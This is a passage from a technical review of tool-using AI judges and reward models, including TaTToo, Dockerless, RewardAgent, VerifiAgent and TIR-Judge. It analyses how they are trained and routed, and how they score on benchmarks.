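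Adding demonstrations without calls would not solve the whole problem, because the need for a tool varies from model to model, as Cheng and colleagues found. A weak student that copies a strong teacher's habit of multiplying from memory will sometimes get the product wrong. If the teacher looks up a fact that the student already knows, the student learns to make a needless call.

Skipped calls are especially hard to correct because nothing in a demonstration marks where a call was missing, so the student learns to skip it too. Labeling skipped calls would require running the student with and without the tool, much as Wu and colleagues did to measure need. Demonstration datasets seldom include such runs.

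### TaTToo, a judge for tables

Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained TaTToo, a process reward model for questions about tables. It scores every step of a solution, not only the final answer. They first studied 500 wrong answers that an existing process reward model had selected. The error was in finding the right part of the table in 47.7% of them, and in working with what had been found in another 34.3%. When they replaced the part of the table a solution had retrieved with a random part, the existing model's scores hardly changed, so it evidently wasn't checking the retrieval.

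Zou and colleagues' dataset has over 60,000 demonstrations. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about tables, and language models wrote a check of each step. The researchers then replaced each calculation in these checks with Python or SQL code and its output, and put in a lookup call wherever a check read a value from the table. Checks with neither stayed as plain text, so the student model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on judgments with and without tools. This rule does not account for what Qwen3-8B could have worked out without tools.

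After SFT, Zou and colleagues trained TaTToo further with GRPO. Step $i$ of a solution earns the judge this reward:

$$s_i = \mathbb{1}\{\hat r_i = r_i\} + \lambda_{\text{cal}}\log \mathcal{R}_\theta(r_i) + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\text{support}(\hat v_i)$$

The first term is 1 if the judge's label $\hat r_i$ for the step matches the known label $r_i$. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the judge gives the known label a higher probability. The third is a bonus if the written check $\hat v_i$ correctly uses the tool outputs.

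The table shows the effect of each stage on TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables. A policy model generated 32 answers per question, and the judge chose one. Majority vote takes the most common answer without using a judge.

| Method | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% |
| TaTToo, demonstrations only | 73.7% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
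| TaTToo, then GRPO with a standard rule-based reward | 73.1% | 75.8% | 28.6% |
| TaTToo, then GRPO with the full reward | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% |

With demonstrations alone, TaTToo was worse than a majority vote at fact checking and no better at data analysis. Training with the full reward improved scores on all three tasks, and the bonus for using tool outputs was the most important part of that reward. Without the bonus, the scores were 74.6%, 76.3% and 30.3%. The overall gain of 10.2% that Zou and colleagues report from the second stage is relative. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 62.3% when averaged over the three tasks and four settings for the number of candidate answers. The averages in their text, 72.3% and 78.5%, do not match their results table.

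TaTToo made too few tool calls after SFT, whereas Themis made too many. TaTToo's demonstrations used a tool for every calculation, but in a case that Zou and colleagues describe, the student still did the arithmetic in text and made mistakes. After GRPO, it wrote a short Python program for the same step. In 500 sampled trajectories, the rate of tool use was 26.3% higher after GRPO than before. Some of that increase may be unnecessary, since the bonus rewards using tool outputs even where the judge would have been right without them.

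### Choosing better demonstrations

Researchers still train judges purely by imitation, but now select the demonstrations more carefully. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *Dockerless*, a judge that decides whether a change to a program fixes a reported fault. Running the project's tests would settle this, but setting up each project to run them takes a lot of work, so Dockerless reads the code instead. It writes two to four questions about the change, such as whether other parts of the program could break, and searches the project's files for answers with read-only commands. It then gives a verdict, along with a score between 0 and 1 based on the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect".

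A teacher model wrote demonstrations for 3,700 reported faults, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched the test results. The trained judge reached an AUC of 81.0 on code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a random correct change scores higher than a random incorrect one. GPT-5.4, prompted but not trained for the task, reached 75.9. Zeng and colleagues describe language-model scorers as judging without looking through the project, so some of the trained judge's advantage may come from its access to the files.

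Dockerless also provided the rewards for training a coding model with GRPO. The trained model fixed 62.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for a version rewarded by real tests and 60.6% for the model both started from. The judge was therefore nearly as good a source of rewards as the tests it replaced.

Keeping only demonstrations with correct verdicts removes many bad ones, but not those in which the teacher guessed correctly. Suppose a teacher can judge 60 of 100 changes and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so about a quarter of the 80 remaining demonstrations will contain reasoning that did not lead to the verdict. The filter also keeps unnecessary tool calls, since these seldom change a verdict. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to answer questions with tools, keeps only teacher trajectories with correct answers, but notes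 that even these may use tools more than necessary.

*OpenVisTool* (2026) adds a test of whether the calls help. It concerns models that answer questions about images, but the method would also work for judges. A separate model, the probe, answers each question several times without tools. It then answers again with the teacher's tool calls and outputs in front of it, but not the teacher's reasoning or answer. The demonstration stays in the dataset only if the tool outputs raise the probe's accuracy by at least a set amount:

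$$\bar p_{\text{tool}} - \bar p_0 \ge \delta$$

This test uses repeated runs to estimate the gain $p_1 - p_0$. It is most useful when the probe is as capable as the student, since the two will then need help with similar questions. The test applies to a whole trajectory, so two needless calls can enter the training data alongside one useful call. It also cannot recover a call the teacher skipped.

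### From copying to practice

Another weakness of a fixed set of demonstrations is that it covers only situations the teacher got into, so a student that sends a badly worded query may have no example of what to do next. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the student writes its own trajectory and the teacher accepts or corrects it along the way, so the student gets guidance in the situations it actually reaches. The teacher can have instructions on when to call a tool and when to stop, which the student never sees but can learn to follow. However, the decision to call a tool still depends on the teacher's instructions, not on what the student needs.

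Reinforcement learning can take into account whether the student needs a tool. *AdaVDR* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about videos by giving more weight to evidence that the model cannot recover without a tool. On one benchmark, the share of necessary calls rose from 54.6% to 76.2%.

Newer judges often train on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues note that earlier process reward models with written reasoning typically stopped after SFT, so they added GRPO. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge to assess the work of coding agents, first on a small number of examples based on a teacher's analysis, then with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of cases labeled only with test results. One version of TIR-Judge also starts from demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

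## Routing responses to verification modules

A developer can also give a reward model tools without training it to call them. A separate component, the router, reads the user's instruction and picks which verification modules to run. Each module is a fixed procedure that checks one aspect of an answer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) presents a system of this kind called RewardAgent. It addresses the problem that conventional reward models may prefer a long, well-written answer even when it contains false statements or ignores the user's requirements.

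### Adding correctness signals to a preference score

RewardAgent gives an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ the following reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a conventional reward model, $a_i$ is the score from verification module $i$, and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are weights. $A_x$ is the set of modules that the router picks for this instruction.

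The weights can change which answer ranks higher, as an example with invented scores shows. A user sets three requirements. Answer A meets two of them and gets 0.15 from the conventional model, while answer B meets all three and gets 0.10. With every weight at 1, B ranks higher because its total is 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 and A's is 0.15 + 0.67 = 0.82. If the module's weight were 0.1, A would rank higher, by 0.22 to 0.20. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.0 and leave adapting them to the instruction for future work.

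The router is a general language model with a short prompt that describes two checks. The constraint check is for instructions that set requirements such as length, keywords or format. The factuality check is for instructions whose answers might contain factual claims. The router receives the instruction but neither answer.

One version of RewardAgent runs on GPT-4o mini, and the other runs on Llama3-8B Instruct, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B writing the code for constraint checks. Both use ArmoRM as the conventional reward model, the only part trained to judge responses. The router gets no training signal when it picks the wrong module, so it cannot improve with use.

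### Checking only where two answers differ

Earlier fact-checking systems such as FactScore look up every claim in an answer, which takes many searches. RewardAgent's factuality module compares two answers and checks only where they disagree. A language model lists the most significant contradictions and writes a query for each. It then gathers evidence from Google or its own knowledge and scores both answers for factual accuracy.

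Suppose two biographies of a chemist agree on everything except the year she won a prize. The module looks up only the year. This saves searches, and it rarely affects the ranking because a claim that both answers share counts equally for or against them. However, the scores are only meaningful for comparing the two answers, since both may score well despite sharing a false claim. A false claim in one answer may also go unchecked if the other answer doesn't mention the subject, because the prompt covers only contradictions.

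By default, the language model supplies the evidence from its own knowledge, so this module calls no outside tools. Live search slightly lowered RewardAgent's overall accuracy.

Peng and colleagues describe the module's score as a whole number from 0 to 1, but their prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10. With equal weights, a score out of 10 would easily outweigh the constraint check, whose score never exceeds 1.

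### Writing a program for each requirement

The instruction-following module covers requirements that a program can test. The example in its prompt is a request for a summary of more than 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The module splits this into three checks and writes a Python function for each that takes the answer and returns true or false. If a function crashes, the language model gets the code and the error message and writes a new version. The module's score is the share of checks that the answer passes.

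The repair step fixes only code that fails to run. A function that counts characters instead of words still runs, so its wrong result goes into the reward uncorrected.

### What wrong routing costs

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and their own IFBench. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini as a prompted judge. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 69.1% without tools. These benchmarks favor RewardAgent somewhat, because its two modules check for the kinds of error the benchmarks contain.

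On IFBench, the largest gain came on the hardest pairs, in which the worse answer breaks only one requirement. Accuracy on these rose from 59.5% with ArmoRM to 78.0% with RewardAgent. When the worse answer broke three or more requirements, the conventional reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B outperformed RewardAgent, 87.2% to 78.7%.

To measure what each module contributes, Peng and colleagues replaced it with a language model that scores the answer directly from a single prompt. They also tested an "oracle" that always runs the factuality module on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the instruction module on IFBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

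| Setting | RM-Bench, GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench, GPT-4o mini | IFBench, GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench, Llama3-8B | JudgeBench, Llama3-8B | IFBench, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent with its router | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Factuality module replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Instruction module replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
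| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Oracle | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, each module helps mainly on the benchmark it suits, and using the router instead of the oracle lowers scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. With Llama3-8B, the router lowers scores by 13.1 points on RM-Bench and 20.2 on JudgeBench. Its JudgeBench score of 52.9% is barely above chance and only one point above ArmoRM alone (51.9%), so poor routing removed nearly all the benefit of the factuality module.

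If the router's only mistake were to leave out the factuality module, accuracy would be roughly $73.1q + 51.9(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of JudgeBench questions on which the router picks that module. This assumes that the questions on which it leaves the module out are no easier or harder than the rest. Accuracy equals 52.9 when $q$ is about 0.05, which means the router would have picked the right module for only about one question in twenty.

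The router probably also ran the instruction module on questions that didn't need it. Replacing that module raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 57.5%, so the original must have been running there and lowering accuracy. Every module's score goes into the sum with full weight, so an irrelevant check can reverse a correct verdict.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With the oracle, Llama3-8B outperforms GPT-4o mini on both factual benchmarks, although it is the weaker judge without modules. Peng and colleagues don't explain why.

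The oracle also makes the same choice for every question in a benchmark, so it is a fixed rule. On all three benchmarks, a developer who knew what kind of question to expect would do better without the router. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this for well-defined settings. They argue that routing saves computation and avoids accumulated errors, but they don't test a version that always runs both modules, so the router's contribution remains unknown.

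### Selecting answers and training a policy model

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent for best-of-N sampling. Llama3-8B Instruct and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers per question for TriviaQA, a trivia test, and for IFEval and CELLO, which test instruction following. The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent selected better answers than ArmoRM, even when the answers came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one inside RewardAgent. The oracle did better still. Using a pairwise module on 32 answers can take a lot of computation, since comparing every pair requires 496 comparisons and even a knockout tournament requires 31.

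In a second application, RewardAgent labeled training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter policy model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions. Peng and colleagues scored the answers with the cheaper Llama3-8B version of RewardAgent, then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction.

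| Test | Before DPO | DPO with ArmoRM's labels | DPO with RewardAgent's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.9 | 58.4 | 59.5 |

Training on ArmoRM's labels made the policy model worse at trivia, while RewardAgent's labels avoided that loss. The gains in instruction following were larger. A judge close to chance on JudgeBench could still produce useful labels, probably because the best and worst of eight answers differ more than the closely matched answers in that benchmark.

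When the answers came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset with answers from several models, RewardAgent's labels beat ArmoRM's on four of seven tests and lost on three, including TruthfulQA and CELLO. RewardAgent's advantage therefore depends on which answers it compares.

### Deciding once or after each result

Choosing the verification modules once, based on the instruction, makes a reward easy to inspect. A developer can see that an answer lost because it failed a comma check, and can rerun that check. To add a module, the developer only has to write a new procedure and a description for the router, without retraining.

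The drawback is that the router chooses its checks before it has any evidence. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful letter about their home town, and the router picks no factuality check. If one answer then claims that the town hosted the Olympics, RewardAgent cannot go back and check this. A judge that chooses tool calls step by step, like TIR-Judge, can decide to check the claim after reading it. But its trajectory is harder to predict, and an early mistake can cause mistakes in later calls.

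*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) falls between these two designs. It uses a language model, without further training, to mark a single solution as correct or incorrect. The model first rewrites the solution as separate steps and checks that they are complete and consistent. It then solves the problem with a Python interpreter, a search engine or a symbolic solver (a program for formal logic), and compares the results. The type of reasoning determines the tool, but the model reads each tool output before deciding whether to make another call.

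On solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, VerifiAgent was right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a plain verification prompt. Its accuracy fell to 75% without tools and to 79% without the first check. In most of these tests, a fixed rule for each dataset would have chosen nearly the same tools. VerifiAgent used Python for 98.6% of its calls on MATH, the search engine for all of them on a commonsense dataset, and the solver for all of them on a logic dataset.

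The design does less well where no tool clearly fits. In tests by You et al., VerifiAgent with Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% on mathematics and 41.3% on chat in RM-Bench.

Han and colleagues also used VerifiAgent to decide when to stop sampling. GPT-4o kept writing solutions to each MATH problem until VerifiAgent accepted one. This raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 solutions per problem, while a majority vote over ten solutions reached 73.5%. The method worked less well when the model writing the solutions was stronger than the verifier. For o3-mini's solutions, VerifiAgent with GPT-4o reached 88.3%, below the 91.1% from a majority vote.

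### Routing each question on a checklist

*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) divides a judgment into smaller parts before routing. The system uses an agent's log to judge whether the agent completed its task. A language model turns the task into yes-or-no questions, and a retriever finds passages in the log relevant to each one. If the passages are insufficient, the system widens its search.

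A classifier then labels each question as factual, coding or reasoning. Factual and coding questions go to a group of agents that can browse the web and run programs, while reasoning questions go to a single language-model call. A final model combines the answers into one verdict.

The classifier's label can determine whether the judge runs the code. In one published example, an agent had written a function that was supposed to standardize a table and return it with a heatmap. The classifier labeled questions about the heatmap and the returned values as reasoning, so a language model answered them by reading the code, and the judge never ran it.

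Errors can start even earlier, in the checklist. In one task, the agent had to play a vampire hunter, and one checklist question was whether the agent had really traveled to the village. No later module could usefully answer it. You et al. call this problem "upstream lock-in" because a faulty early step limits every later one.

The evidence for Auto-Eval Judge is weak. On 42 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, it agreed with the human verdict on 26, compared with 24 for GPT-4o reading only the final output. On 38 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, it agreed on 28, again compared with 24. But the agent had completed 28 of those 38 tasks, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done equally well. Bhonsle and colleagues also report that the GPT-4o baseline recognized every successful programming task, which would give it at least 28 correct verdicts there, not 24.

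### Routers that learn from results

Some training systems avoid the routing problem by assigning a verifier to each training example in advance. In *One RL to See Them All* (2025), which trains models on visual tasks, answers to mathematics or counting problems, for example, go to a program that compares them with the known answer. This works when the developer chooses the training problems, but not for a new instruction from a user.

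A router can also learn which choices lead to correct verdicts. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) trained a router to choose among four conventional reward models. They ran all four on 50,402 labeled preference pairs and recorded which ones were right. They then used the cases where two models disagreed to teach the router to rank the correct one higher. Unlike RewardAgent's router, it reads both answers as well as the prompt.

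On new pairs from one of the training datasets, the trained router picked a correct reward model 90.3% of the time, while the best single reward model was right on 81.4%. On RewardBench 2, which the router had not trained on, it scored 87.9% and the best single model scored 87.7%. Both tests include only pairs that at least one of the four reward models judges correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. The same method could train a router for verification modules, but the RewardBench 2 result suggests that what the router learns might not carry over to unfamiliar instructions.

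Wu and Lu also let the router keep learning during DPO. The router gets a higher reward when the policy model's loss on the chosen label is lower. This loss measures how well the label fits what the policy model already prefers, not whether the label is correct. In a simulation with known labels, the further learning raised the router's accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *RouteAudit* whether trained routers do better than fixed choices. They used 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, each with one answer from a small model and one from a larger model. Routers could consult up to three verifiers before a separate network chose an answer. The researchers trained 480 routers of six types, with a small penalty for each verifier call.

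At the main per-call penalty tested, none of the six router types did better than the best fixed choice, running the same single verifier on every problem. That verifier matched the accuracy of running all of them, about 90%, with a half to two thirds fewer calls. Comparing the routers only with the full set would therefore have credited them with savings that are possible without routing.

The verifiers often made the same mistakes, so checking with a second one added little. All of them used language models to check the same answers, and none ran a program. Routing may be more useful when the modules fail in different ways, as a search engine and a Python checker should. The test could also have missed a real benefit, since in simulations the statistical method detected a true gain of three percentage points only 44% of the time.

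Routers can also learn to make several choices in sequence. *Router-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that queries other language models over several rounds. It reads each reply before choosing which model to query next, so it can recover from a poor first choice. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and how much the queries cost, with a penalty of 1 for output in the wrong format. Router-R1 answers questions, but a model that judges answers could be trained the same way if its reward depended on whether its verdict was correct.

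## Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

A judge can learn to call tools from a reward for correct verdicts, without seeing examples of calls. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge largely this way. For each training example, the judge writes several trajectories, some with Python programs and some without. Training then reinforces the trajectories that reach the right verdict, including every call they contain.

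### How a label on the verdict trains a call

The invented judge is right 60% of the time when it counts Os by reading and 90% of the time when it runs a program. If it runs a program in half of its trajectories, its average reward is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Trajectories with a program have an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.35, and those without one have −0.35. Training therefore makes the judge more likely to run a program, although no label marks that choice as right.

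More generally, suppose that calling is a single yes-or-no choice and the judge calls in a share $q$ of its trajectories. The average push on the log-odds of calling is then

$$q(1-q)\,\frac{p_1-p_0}{\sigma}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the judge's accuracy without and with the call, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The gain $p_1-p_0$, which is missing from the loss for copying demonstrations, appears here, and it is the judge's own gain, not a teacher's. If a call lowers accuracy, the push is negative. The cost of a call is still missing, so a needless call, for which $p_1=p_0$, gets no push in either direction.

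The factor $q(1-q)$ means that a judge has to make some tool calls before it can learn from them. If the invented judge ran a program in only 1% of its trajectories, the push would be about 25 times weaker than at 50%. A group of eight trajectories would usually contain no call to compare with the rest.

### Training data with and without a use for code

Xu and colleagues collected 26,361 examples, of which 12,450 are pointwise, 12,450 are pairwise, and 1,461 are listwise.

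| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,036 |
| Code | 6,472 |
| Helpfulness in chat | 4,000 |
| General reasoning | 3,590 |
| Instruction following | 3,263 |
| Safety | 1,000 |

Human preferences supply the labels for chat and safety. For chat, the researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. For instruction following and much of the mathematics and reasoning, they labeled answers from four open models with a checking program or an answer key. Each listwise example has one right answer and three to five wrong ones that reach a different final result. The researchers also removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with a benchmark.

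About a fifth of the examples are on chat and safety, and these offer little for a program to check. Xu and colleagues include them so that the judge learns when reasoning in text is enough. The judge doesn't learn this from its verdicts alone. One set of prompts offers Python and suggests uses for it, such as counting words or running test cases. Another set, presumably for chat and safety, doesn't mention Python and asks for harmless answers. The reward also favors trajectories without code in these two domains. The training therefore mostly leaves TIR-Judge to choose when to call Python in mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following, but steers it away from calls in chat and safety.

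### The training objective

TIR-Judge learns with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, the judge writes $G=8$ trajectories $s_1,\dots,s_G$, and training raises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{\sum_i |s_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\Bigg]$$

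The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability now with its probability when the judge wrote the trajectory, and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of trajectory $i$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.3$, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.3 times its old value when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.8 times when the advantage is negative. The last term is a small penalty ($\beta=0.01$) for drifting from the reference model. Because the sum runs over all tokens in the group, a long trajectory has more weight than a short one.

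In pointwise judging, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge scores the better answer higher than the worse one, so a tie earns nothing. A correct verdict that fails the reward's conditions on format and tool use earns only 0.1.

DAPO drops every prompt for which all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a prompt will get all eight verdicts right about two thirds of the time, so DAPO usually drops such prompts and training concentrates on harder ones. Because the filter depends only on verdicts, it drops a group of eight correct trajectories even when some contain broken code and receive lower rewards. The judge therefore learns nothing from that difference in reward.

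A failed program returns an error message, which in Python can run to many lines. Xu and colleagues keep only the last line, which normally names the error. This leaves more of the 8,192-token limit for the judge's reasoning, but it may remove details of where the program failed.

### Masking tool outputs

A trajectory also contains text that the judge didn't generate, such as the interpreter's output that Response A has 58 Os. The judge reads those tokens, but Xu and colleagues mask them (leave them out of the loss) in both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They say that the judge might otherwise memorize outputs and that masking makes training more stable, but they report no run without it.

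Another reason for masking is that the objective adjusts the probabilities of tokens according to the verdict that followed. Without masking, a correct verdict would train the judge to produce "58" by itself, although the call is meant to get that number from the interpreter. A wrong verdict would make "58" less likely even though the count was correct.

Themis, by contrast, included tool outputs in its training loss, which helped in most tests. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, this raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 94.2%. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 76.1% on Google items and from 90.5% to 95.1% on Wikipedia items. It did not change on calendar, weather and code items.

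These results don't contradict the case for masking in reinforcement learning, because Themis learned to predict outputs from fixed demonstrations, without a reward. Its test questions also used the same tools as its training questions, so familiarity with their outputs could have helped. On 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a different dataset of human preferences, the version without the output term scored slightly higher, by 55.8% to 55.0% before further training and 71.7% to 70.0% after, but these differences amount to only a few pairs. Themis's results are relevant to the fine-tuning stage of TIR-Judge, where masking may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

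### Starting with a teacher or without one

Reinforcement learning works poorly if the judge can't yet write useful programs, so Xu and colleagues tried two ways of preparing it. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they collected about 10,000 trajectories in which a teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash with a Python interpreter, reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned the judge on these trajectories and then applied reinforcement learning.

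TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and improves in a cycle:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the original model directly.
2. The resulting judge writes four trajectories per prompt. The researchers discard any with a wrong verdict, a wrong format or a code error. From the rest, they keep the one with the fewest calls for each prompt, and the shortest if there is a tie.
3. They fine-tune the original model on these trajectories.
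4. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Step 2 is known as rejection sampling. Step 3 starts again from the original weights, so only the selected trajectories carry over from one cycle to the next. Choosing the trajectory with the fewest calls also discourages needless calls somewhat, which a reward based only on the verdict does not do. After each cycle, the researchers keep the version that does best on validation data. Xu and colleagues set aside 5% of the prompts in each task for this purpose.

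The table compares the two versions as pairwise judges, with accuracy in percent. CodeJudgeBench tests judgments of generated code.

| Benchmark | Distill 4B | Zero 4B | Distill 8B | Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 71.3 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 78.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 70.5 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

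The clearest difference is Zero's lead on PPE Correctness. The lead holds when scores are averaged over both answer orders, at 75.8% to 71.1% for the 4B models and 75.6% to 72.8% for the 8B models. With pointwise judging, Zero is ahead at 4B (69.8% to 65.9%) and slightly behind at 8B (70.3% to 71.0%). At 8B, Distill is better than Zero at judging instruction following, both on IFBench and on the instruction-following part of PPE (85.7% to 80.8%).

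These results show that a judge can learn to use Python well without a teacher. They don't show that copying a teacher does harm, because the 8-billion-parameter Zero also received far more reinforcement learning (23 hours against 8.5 on the same hardware), which may explain its lead.

The teacher's scores suggest that the student only partly copied its abilities. On the mathematics questions in PPE, the teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash with Python, scores 87.5%, below Distill 8B (90.4%) and Zero 8B (94.0%). On the programming questions, it scores 85.2%, while Distill 8B scores only 63.2%. Xu and colleagues recommend Distill when the teacher is noticeably better than the student, and Zero when no better teacher exists or when data cannot be sent to a teacher for privacy reasons.

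The 4B version of Zero outscores the 8B version on PPE, but it starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release than the 8B version's starting model, Qwen3-8B. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

Reinforcement learning seems essential to the cycle. Repeating only rejection sampling and fine-tuning brought modest gains, while the full cycle brought substantial ones, and further cycles added more.

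### A text-only judge trained on the same data

TIR-Judge's scores combine the effects of the tool, the training data and reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the tool, Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with Python did better than the text-only judge on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

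This comparison is the best evidence that TIR-Judge's gains depend partly on its tool calls, but it covers one round of direct reinforcement learning, not the finished judges, and the results appear in a bar chart without numbers. Xu and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering. A text-only judge that reasons at greater length might close some of the gap.

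Results from Hong and colleagues make this plausible. They trained a text-only judge from the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 model, using another GRPO variant and a reward for correct verdicts. It scored 81.9% on RM-Bench, against 80.8% for the 4B version of TIR-Judge-Zero. The text-only judge scored higher in mathematics (94.0% to 92.3%) and code (73.8% to 66.4%), where a Python interpreter should help most, and lower in chat (68.9% to 77.3%).

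The two groups used different training data and prompts, and Hong and colleagues had tuned their prompt for their base model. Hong and colleagues' test conditions may also be slightly more favorable. They measured 75.0% on RM-Bench for the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, while Xu and colleagues measured 72.4%, although the two groups' figures for the 32-billion-parameter version almost agree. The comparison shows that a judge of this size can do very well on RM-Bench without Python, but because of these differences it can't show that Python did any harm.

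### Against larger text-only judges

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B matches text-only judges four times its size on PPE Correctness, but only because it is far better on one of the benchmark's five parts. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. RRM is another text-only judge, trained with reinforcement learning on 420,000 examples.

| Part of PPE Correctness | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RM-R1 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
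| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 58.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 68.8 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 80.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Average | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.3 |

Without IFEval, TIR-Judge would average 74.5%, and the larger judges 78.8% and 79.0%. IFEval tests requirements such as word counts and capital letters, which a short program can check exactly but a larger language model still gets wrong. TIR-Judge was also trained on such requirements, so its lead on IFEval comes from that training as well as from the tool. On the programming questions, running code did not make up for TIR-Judge's smaller size.

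The larger judges are also ahead on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. On CodeJudgeBench, TIR-Judge (69.3%) falls between RM-R1 (65.8%) and RRM (76.3%).

TIR-Judge outperforms text-only judges of similar size. The best of these on PPE, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, averages 66.9%, 8.8 points below Zero 8B. Without IFEval, the gap is 4.1 points.

In listwise judging on RewardBench 2, Zero 8B scores 73.4%, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, the highest score among the models tested. It does better than Claude in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) and much worse in factuality (64.8% to 82.7%). The judge can't verify factual claims with a Python interpreter that has no access to outside information.

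### Picking the best of many answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether TIR-Judge improves the answers a user would see. Four policy models each wrote 16 solutions to each of 60 problems, 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. A pairwise judge then picked one solution per problem in a knockout tournament. The table gives one total of solved problems for the two weaker policy models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B, and another for the two stronger ones, Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

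| Method | Weaker models, of 120 | Stronger models, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 17 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 25 | 96 |
| RRM 7B | 38 | 96 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 52 | 96 |

TIR-Judge beats a majority vote on AIME only when weaker models generate the answers. With stronger models, the vote does equally well. A weaker model may solve a problem in only a few of its 16 attempts, so the vote picks a wrong answer, but a good judge can still find the right one. On most problems, the stronger models either succeed repeatedly or fail on all or nearly all attempts, so a judge would have little room to improve on the vote.

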